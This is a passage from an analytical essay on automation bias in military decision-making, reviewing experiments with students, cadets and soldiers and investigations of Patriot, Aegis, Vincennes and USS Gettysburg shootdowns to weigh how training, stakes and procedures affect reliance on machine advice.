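In one scenario, 70 students imagined flying a two-engined airliner when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, but the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing, and the students had to choose which engine to shut down. Skitka varied the reliability of both sources and whether the nearest airport was close or far, since a distant airport made a wrong choice more dangerous. The students mostly followed the more reliable source, and the distance had no effect on which source they followed. On average, they favoured neither the computer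 nor the gauges.

The stakes did matter when the choice was between acting and doing nothing. Another 61 students imagined supervising a nuclear power station. For half of them, the computer reported that the reactor was overheating while the gauges showed nothing wrong, and the other half saw the reverse. An emergency shutdown would cut off electricity to thousands of homes. In some cases, failing to shut down an overheating reactor could also release radioactivity.

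Skitka's average scores imply that students shut the reactor down in about 68% of cases when the computer raised the alarm and 69% when the gauges did. They therefore responded to the alarm whatever its source. They leaned towards a shutdown even when radioactivity was not a risk, and much more strongly when it was. In a similar scenario about a car with possible engine trouble, the danger lay in stopping. Students tended to stop in a safe neighbourhood whichever source reported the fault, but showed no preference for stopping in a dangerous one.

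In these studies, the stakes changed how willing people were to act but had little effect on whether they believed the computer. Their effect on over-reliance would therefore depend on whether acting or holding back is more dangerous. A crew that may be under attack has a strong reason to act on any alarm, even a false one, while an analyst deciding whether to bomb a house has a strong reason to hold back, even when the machine is right.

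The participants were students imagining disasters, and Skitka told them all what the gauges showed. People who fear a terrible outcome may put more effort into checking the gauges, so the studies left out the step at which motivation is most likely to help.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky asked serving soldiers to make a simulated decision with much graver consequences. *Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract quoted by Schneier, the researchers reconstructed the interface and functions of a real decision-support system used in targeting, then tested how it affected combat decisions.

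In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The gap was clearest when the strike was likely to cause a lot of collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). It disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The abstract is slightly more cautious and describes "explainable AI" features as reducing the aversion to relying on the system.

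This is good evidence that military personnel do not automatically defer to a machine, contrary to what many writers on the law and ethics of war have assumed. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias in this setting, but warns that it is a single study with clear limitations.

However, willingness to approve a strike is different from accuracy. Suppose that soldiers approve 80% of the strikes that analysts recommend and 70% of those that a system recommends, whether or not the target is genuine. These soldiers are averse to the system relative to the analysts, but they still approve 70% of the mistaken strikes it recommends, which is heavy over-reliance by the definition used for the aircraft task. Comparing the two advisers shows that the machine had less influence than a person would have had, but not how often soldiers followed either into a mistake.

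It also doesn't show that the soldiers were wrong to prefer the analysts. If a real system misidentifies people more often than analysts do, soldiers are right to trust it less.

The cut-off formula suggests that a small, constant difference in trust could produce the larger gap at high collateral damage. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the prospect of killing civilians makes people dislike machines more. Suppose a soldier thinks an analyst's report is 90% likely to be right and the system's report 85% likely. With few civilians nearby, wrongly striking might seem about as bad as wrongly holding back, so the cut-off is 50% and the soldier approves both strikes. With many civilians nearby, wrongly striking might seem seven times as bad, which raises the cut-off to 87.5%. The soldier then approves only the strike that the analyst recommends, and so appears averse to the machine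 only when many lives are at risk.

Researchers could test whether higher stakes reduce trust itself by asking participants, at both levels of expected harm, how likely each report is to be right. If participants rated the system's reports as less likely to be right when more civilians were in danger, but rated the analysts' reports the same, the stakes would be changing what soldiers believe about the machine as well as how certain they need to be.

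The effect of the added information is also hard to judge without knowing which strikes were mistaken. An explanation that helps soldiers recognise a genuine target improves their decisions, but one that only makes a recommendation look well founded could raise approval of both right and wrong strikes, as the explanations with example cases seemed to do in the experiment on explanation styles. Either kind of explanation could narrow the gap between human and machine advisers.

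The Israeli personnel also behaved differently from the West Point cadets, who changed their answers about as rarely for an analyst as for an algorithm. The stakes may explain the difference, since the cadets only had to identify an aircraft and nobody in their scenario would die as a direct result. But the two groups also differed in nationality and military experience, and the Israelis took part after a long public argument about AI targeting in Gaza.

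### The reports from Gaza

Reports about that war raise the most serious objection to the Israeli findings. Israel's forces have used a system called Gospel to recommend targets and another called Lavender to search databases of suspected fighters. Early press reports said that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike after Lavender produced a name. If so, soldiers in combat approved machine recommendations with almost no scrutiny, even though soldiers in an experiment hesitated.

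Kahn and colleagues consider those early reports "likely incorrect". Drawing on later reporting from 2024, they say the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that human commanders had chosen to accept under Israel's rules of engagement. The NZ Herald reports that an intelligence analyst vets each recommendation and a senior officer adds those that pass to a bank of targets. It also reports that Lavender scores each person's likelihood of belonging to a militant group as a percentage, which lets the army produce many potential targets quickly.

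Lawyers disagree about what follows from that speed. An article in *JUSTICE*, a journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, describes the objection that such fast suggestions leave no room for meaningful human judgement, and so fall short of the duty to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. It replies that the Israeli military's standard procedures require several steps to confirm that a target is military and to limit harm to civilians. Written procedures are much weaker evidence of how carefully tired analysts carry out each step than of what the army asks them to do.

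Even an accurate record of approval times would not show whether there was automation bias. A quick approval can be correct, and someone can look at a screen for ten minutes without taking in the evidence, as some of the students in the life-support simulation apparently did. Investigators would need to know how often the system was wrong and how many of its errors the analysts caught.

Deliberate policy can also produce errors that look like automation bias. If commanders accept every identification that a system rates at 80% or more, and the ratings are accurate, up to a fifth of the accepted identifications could be wrong. Many innocent people might die as a result, but the cause would be the commanders' choice of threshold, which teaching junior officers about automation bias would not change.

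The experiment's findings and the worst reports could both be true, because soldiers in an experiment do not work through hundreds of recommendations under pressure from superiors. Shereshevsky also describes how AI could lead to far more strikes even if soldiers had no automation bias and were reluctant to approve its recommendations. A human-led process might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day, or about 18,250 a year. If soldiers approved 80% of the human-led targets and only 40% of the system's, they would approve 80 strikes from the human-led process and 7,300 from the AI system.

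### What soldiers and cadets say

Surveys of military attitudes to AI mostly suggest cautious enthusiasm. Kahn and colleagues draw on Lushenko and Sparrow (2024) and Lushenko (2025), in which military respondents trusted AI in theory but had a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI". Kahn and colleagues took this as a reason to expect that cadets would be optimistic about the technology and discerning about its use.

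Such answers are consistent with the motive argument, since people who expect to work with a dangerous tool might think hard about its limits. But believing that humans should supervise AI is much easier than noticing when a particular recommendation is wrong. In the West Point experiment, similar levels of stated trust went with very different behaviour. The attitude surveys are useful for predicting whether officers will welcome a system, but much less useful for predicting how many of its mistakes they will catch.

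### Cadets with a robot adviser

Researchers who observed other cadets' behavior found much less resistance to advice. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) describes a three-month exercise with 62 US military cadets, average age 19, who were taking a course in military strategy. The researchers randomly assigned 21 cadets to work with a human assistant and 41 to work with a robot that had a realistic human-like face. Both kinds of assistant helped with the same command tasks, including gathering intelligence and checking targets.

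At the end, each cadet faced an invented wartime dilemma with five options. These ran from sacrificing all the soldiers and saving all the civilians to the reverse, with three compromises in between. The test had three stages:

1. The cadet chose an option without advice.
2. The assistant recommended keeping total deaths as low as possible, which in this dilemma favoured saving the soldiers. The cadet chose again and explained why.
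3. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to keep civilian deaths as low as possible even if more soldiers died. The cadet made a final choice.

| | Robot assistant | Human assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their choice after the first advice | 20 of 41 (49%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Of those, changed again after the opposite advice | 18 of 20 | 10 of 10 |

Sixteen of the 30 cadets who had changed their minds returned to their original choice. The rates for robot and human advisers look almost identical, but the groups were so small that the true difference after the first advice could be about 25 percentage points in either direction.

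The dilemma had no correct answer, so none of these changes counts as a commission error. The experiment also had no group that answered again without advice. Some cadets might have changed their choice just because they were asked to reconsider, or because they took the request as a sign that their first choice was wrong. But cadets who chose the recommended option at first could not move towards it, so the 48% overall may understate how persuasive the advice was.

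These cadets had much the same career ahead of them as those at West Point, and the subject was explicitly life and death. If career incentives and high stakes made people generally resistant to advice, far fewer than half should have changed their answers. West Point cadets changed theirs in only about 14% of rounds with advice, likely because they could check the advice against a picture that most of them could read. A cadet deciding how many civilians a soldier's life is worth has no comparable evidence, and may find each new argument persuasive. If so, wanting to get the answer right protects people mainly when they have some way to find it.

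### Trainee officers behind a simulated gun

By contrast, machine advice seemed to have no effect in an Australian experiment. In August and September 2024, Dobos and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, most of them in their third year. Each trainee played a gunner with a remotely operated weapon, protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. The trainees watched 12 video clips, each about 20 seconds long, in which a stranger appeared near those colleagues, and could shoot by clicking a mouse. Their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

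In some clips the stranger had a weapon, and shooting was the right decision. In others the stranger had a camera or a phone, and shooting was wrong. Some clips had correct labels of the kind that object-recognition software produces, some had incorrect ones, and the rest had none.

Neither the presence of labels nor their accuracy had a statistically significant effect on whether trainees made the right decision. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees trusted what they could see for themselves. The researchers had also warned the trainees that the labels might be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels. The warning probably doesn't fully explain the result, since Skitka's students received a similar one and still followed most of the wrong instructions. Skitka's students had to divide their attention among several tasks, whereas the trainees had only one scene to watch.

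Ignoring the labels was not obviously good. Taken at face value, the published coefficients for the clearer version of one set of clips imply that trainees decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when the stranger had a camera, which means they shot most of the people with cameras. In the blurrier version, they were right about the camera only 14% of the time. Correct labels could have prevented many of these mistakes, but the trainees apparently made little use of them. In the other set, trainees viewing the clearer version were right about 95% of the time, so correct labels could hardly have helped.

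The experiment was too small to show that labels make no difference. In the clearer clips with rifles and cameras, a correct label could, within the margin of error, have doubled the odds of a right decision compared with an incorrect one. For someone who is right 29% of the time with an incorrect label, that would mean being right about 45% of the time with a correct one. The trainees also gave no answer before seeing the labels, and the labels named objects without recommending whether to fire. The results therefore do not provide rates of over-reliance or under-reliance to compare with those from the aircraft task.

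The trainees were also future officers, with a strong professional reason to learn when to trust a machine. Nearly half had completed a university course in military ethics, and all had practised shooting scenarios in training. Despite this career incentive and the life-or-death scenario, most of them still shot a person holding a camera, if the coefficients are a fair guide, whether or not they saw a label that could have warned them.

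## Air-defence crews and what they learn after commissioning

After commissioning, new officers attend a school for their branch, take a course on the system they will operate, and join a unit with its own procedures. Each stage can build on or undo what the academy taught them about machine advice. Air defence is a good example because its crews have worked since the 1980s with software that can identify a target and fire at it, and because investigators have examined some of their worst mistakes in detail.

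The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and launches interceptors at those it classifies as threats. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in that war, including these two. The general in charge of air-defence training asked the Army Research Laboratory to study the incidents. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist there, concluded that the crews showed automation bias but traced it to decisions other people had made years earlier.

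### One minute to identify a Tornado

The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what happened on the ground:

1. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on the display indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them.
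2. The system sent the track an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, known as IFF (identification friend or foe). It received no reply.
3. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

Several faults had combined to produce that symbol. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered types from around the world, and the Tornado's descent fitted it. The aircraft's IFF had probably lost power without warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

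The crew therefore had little chance of noticing the mistake. The missing IFF reply looked like confirmation, but Patriot had already used it to classify the track, so it was not independent evidence. It was also weak evidence. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that encrypted IFF performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many exercises. The wider air picture or a little more time could have helped. The RAF's inquiry concluded that Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

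Shooting it down was a commission error. Whether it was also automation bias depends on how much confidence the system deserved.

### How a rare fault became a common one

Patriot's record looks excellent or alarming depending on what one counts. The Defense Science Board reports nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in a war with about 41,000 coalition sorties. Two friendly aircraft lost to Patriot is about one for every 20,500 sorties. If f is the chance that a friendly sortie draws fire, N is the number of friendly sorties and M is the number of enemy missiles, all of which the system engages, then the share of engagements aimed at friends is:

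fN / (fN + M)

With 41,000 friendly sorties and nine missiles, two of the 11 engagements, or 18%, were mistaken. Had there been only nine friendly sorties, the same fault rate per sortie would have made about one engagement in 20,000 mistaken. This calculation is rough, since many sorties never came near a Patriot battery and others passed several. The Board describes Patriot's largely automatic design as suited to a heavy missile attack, and the calculation shows why such software could do badly in a sky full of friendly aircraft.

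A crew that had learned only that Patriot rarely mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile would have expected far too few false alarms. The reliability of an alarm also seemed to depend on its type. By Hawley's count, nine of the ten engagements of supposed ballistic missiles were against real ones, whereas the only engagement of a supposed anti-radiation missile destroyed the Tornado. One case cannot establish an error rate, but RAF investigators thought that the known threat from Iraq justified a much narrower definition of an anti-radiation missile. The crew needed to know how Patriot was likely to perform in this war, which general AI literacy would not have taught them.

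### An order with an unintended effect

The loss of the F/A-18 involved a different kind of mistake, at least according to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017). After the Tornado incident, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. Patriot could then stay in automatic mode without firing until somebody returned a launcher to "ready".

Patriot then reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker looked for the missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

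US Central Command gave a different account in its summary, according to a press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. In that account, personnel were satisfied that the detection was accurate and that the missile threatened US forces, and a command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. If this account is right, officers accepted a wrong identification and chose to fire, as in the Tornado case. On Hawley's account, nobody had yet chosen to fire, and the director either did not know or forgot what the order would make the machine do. Teaching officers to question recommendations might prevent the error Central Command describes, but to prevent the one Hawley describes, they would have to know the system's modes well enough to remember them under pressure.

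Hawley also reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the director, who had not aborted the engagement after launch. He considered this unfair and an example of hindsight. Central Command's spokeswoman said that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### What the crews had learned about Patriot's errors

According to Hawley's 2007 report, the Army already had evidence from a series of operational tests that Patriot misclassified tracks, but software upgrades did not fully fix the problem and the information never reached operator training or unit procedures. Crews learned instead to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. The RAF's inquiry describes their training in almost the same words and adds that the training did not focus on identifying false alarms.

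The Army's assessments of crews made this worse. Its own board of inquiry criticised training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement. Because evaluations tested the same drills, a crew could qualify as ready for combat without showing that it could judge a doubtful track. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions at battery and battalion level. A cadet who had learned to question machine advice could have joined such a unit and received no credit for questioning it.

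When Patriot entered service in 1984, Army guidance directed crews not to use its automatic mode, which engineers had adapted from a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In the 1991 Gulf War, ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each step by hand, and Patriot's apparent success against them made the Army confident in automatic operation. Hawley writes that the Army then used less experienced crews and trained them less. By 2002, official guidance made automatic engagement the default, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

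Hawley has a personal stake in this history. He had warned about automatic operation in a 1992 working paper, and he recounts an investigator telling him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. But the Defense Science Board and the RAF's inquiry also found that crews had been trained to trust the system. It is less clear whether better training would have saved either aircraft, because no investigation could compare these crews with better-trained ones facing the same displays. The crew that shot down the Tornado also had so little information that even an expert might have fired.

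### What changed, and what did not

As an immediate remedy after the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers specifically authorised it. This protected friendly aircraft, but Hawley notes that there is often too little time to get permission before a ballistic missile arrives. A rule can therefore impose under-reliance on a whole force, just as the earlier doctrine had imposed over-reliance. Patriot did not fire again in that war, and luckily no more ballistic missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

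The Army improved its training in ways that resemble the practice with failing automation described earlier. It added scenarios similar to the 2003 incidents and taught trainees how to query the system for evidence that supports or contradicts its classification. It also accepted that Patriot is sometimes wrong, which Hawley considers perhaps the most important change.

Hawley was much less satisfied with the time crews had to learn. Courses were not substantially longer by 2017, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became fully proficient. The same kinds of incident still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script. He gives no figures, so it is unclear whether these incidents had become less common. Still, the pattern suggests that crews may learn to recognise the failures they have rehearsed without getting much better at handling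 new ones. The Defense Science Board had recommended training with "unbriefed surprises" for this reason.

Hawley argues that crews should learn from experience when they can trust a system and when it needs closer scrutiny, using hard cases that extend their understanding of it. He does not want them to distrust everything. In a large missile attack, a crew that insisted on checking every track could be overwhelmed.

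### Where the Navy puts human judgement

The US Navy's Aegis system does a similar job on warships. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita use it to show how two services can manage comparable technology differently. Both systems let people choose how much to delegate. In Aegis, a "doctrine" is a set of rules that the crew can activate in the software.

| What the software does | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
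| Leaves the crew to identify each track | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Assigns an identity, such as friend or hostile | Identification doctrine | Automatic identification mode |
| Picks out threats and leaves the crew to fire | Auto SM doctrine | Semi-automatic engagement mode |
| Fires unless someone stops it | Auto-Special doctrine | Automatic engagement mode |

The services differed mainly in how they used these options. The Army preferred Patriot's automatic mode, whereas the Navy involved several qualified officers and enlisted sailors in identifying a track, even when Aegis could do it alone. But keeping a person in the decision did not always prevent mistakes by Patriot crews. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita note that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, and someone confirmed the engagement of a misidentified track.

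The evidence cited for the Navy's scepticism includes a 1991 training manual, which warned that IFF equipment might be faulty and told crews to get as many aircraft as possible to investigate a contact that did not reply. But it added that if time was short and no correct reply came, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A Navy crew that followed this rule with one minute to decide might well have fired at the Tornado too. The services' attitudes to automation may have differed more when there was time to investigate than in an emergency.

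The comparison also can't show which service made fewer mistakes. It doesn't give the number of engagements in which crews followed or overruled each system, and ships and Patriot batteries face different threats and have different numbers of people. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita reasonably conclude only that both approaches carry risks.

### What went wrong aboard the Vincennes

Their main example of the Navy's risk is the Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing nearly 300 people. By their account, Aegis correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier.

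The West Point study treats this as a case of people rejecting a machine's correct output. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write instead that the crew "did not seem to recognize the information". People can reject a machine's advice only if they know what it is. A crew that misreads a climb as a descent needs a clearer display or more practice reading it under stress, and would gain little from being told to trust the system more.

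It is also unclear whether Aegis made a recommendation. In the comparison of modes, a crew member assigns the identity unless an automatic doctrine is active, and the example identities are friend, unknown and hostile rather than civilian. Aegis may therefore have displayed correct data about the aircraft without labelling it an airliner. If so, the crew misread the data, and the shootdown is a poor example of algorithm aversion as defined here.

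The system's design may have contributed. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns as evidence for a theory that flaws in software development and in how armed forces acquire systems contribute to military accidents. Software can have the correct altitude but display it in a way that a frightened crew misreads.

According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, the Vincennes case shows that people trained to be sceptical of a system can still misinterpret it. But the training manual they quote appeared three years after the shootdown, so it is weak evidence of what the crew had learned. The Navy may have become more sceptical because of the shootdown.

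### A team that did not correct its captain

A more recent shootdown shows that one well-trained person may achieve little without a team's support. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea and destroyed one, whose crew survived. The ship had identified the jet as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

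Task & Purpose reports that investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and found that action at several levels could have prevented it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident to too few opportunities for the cruiser to train with the rest of its group, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague is making a mistake.

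The delay after the launch is just as troubling. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, and word spread that the ship might have fired on friendly aircraft. Yet the battle watch captain gave no order to break off the engagement or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of possible friendly fire, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

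The Navy's summary is unclear about whether Aegis or a sailor first classified the jets as missiles, so this may not have been automation bias. Either way, a junior officer who doubted the identification would have had to say so quickly, and someone senior would have had to listen. An academy can teach cadets to speak up, but whether that training works depends on how the ship's officers respond.

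### When the procedure causes the error

Educating individuals can reduce errors only where they have a choice. The crew that shot down the Tornado followed their training and their rules of engagement. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command reached the same conclusion as the RAF about the rules. Errors that an army's orders require, like those from the targeting threshold discussed earlier, are not individual bias.

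Suppose a crew receives 100 wrong recommendations and its procedures require it to accept 70 of them. Better education lowers the error rate on the other 30 from 18% to 8%, roughly the rates for the public and the cadets in the West Point experiment. Errors on those 30 fall by more than half, but the crew's total falls only from about 75 to 72. Changing the procedures would prevent far more errors, though it might also make the crew reject correct warnings.

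In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a crew fired because of a rule or by choice. Rules of engagement often permit crews to fire without requiring it, and the crew that shot down the Tornado could have waited. But they had learned to engage early, and they believed a missile was about to hit them. Researchers could separate the effects of rules and training in a simulator by showing crews with and without extra training the same false track under different rules. If the extra training reduced errors only when the rules encouraged crews to wait, its benefit would depend on the rules.

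Officers also write procedures, choose operating modes and decide how to assess crews. Hawley traces the 2003 shootdowns partly to trainers, commanders and the people who developed Patriot's procedures. What cadets learn about machine advice could therefore have its largest effect when they are senior enough to set the rules. This is another reason to test mid-career and senior officers, as the West Point researchers recommend.

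An army could find out whether later training preserves an academy's lessons by testing the same officers when they are commissioned, after their system course and after a year in their unit. If they rejected wrong advice at first but followed it after the course, the course would be the first place to look for the cause. The tests should also include correct advice, because officers who had only become warier would reject more of that too.

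The Patriot record suggests what training for current targeting tools should include. Officers who use the targeting software Maven Smart System need to know how often it is wrong about each kind of target in the places where they will use it, because a good overall accuracy rate can hide many false alarms. They also need to know exactly what happens after each approval they give, and to practise finding the software's mistakes by checking a source it has not already used. Their commanders would then have to give them enough time to check, even when the software can produce targets faster than they can examine them.
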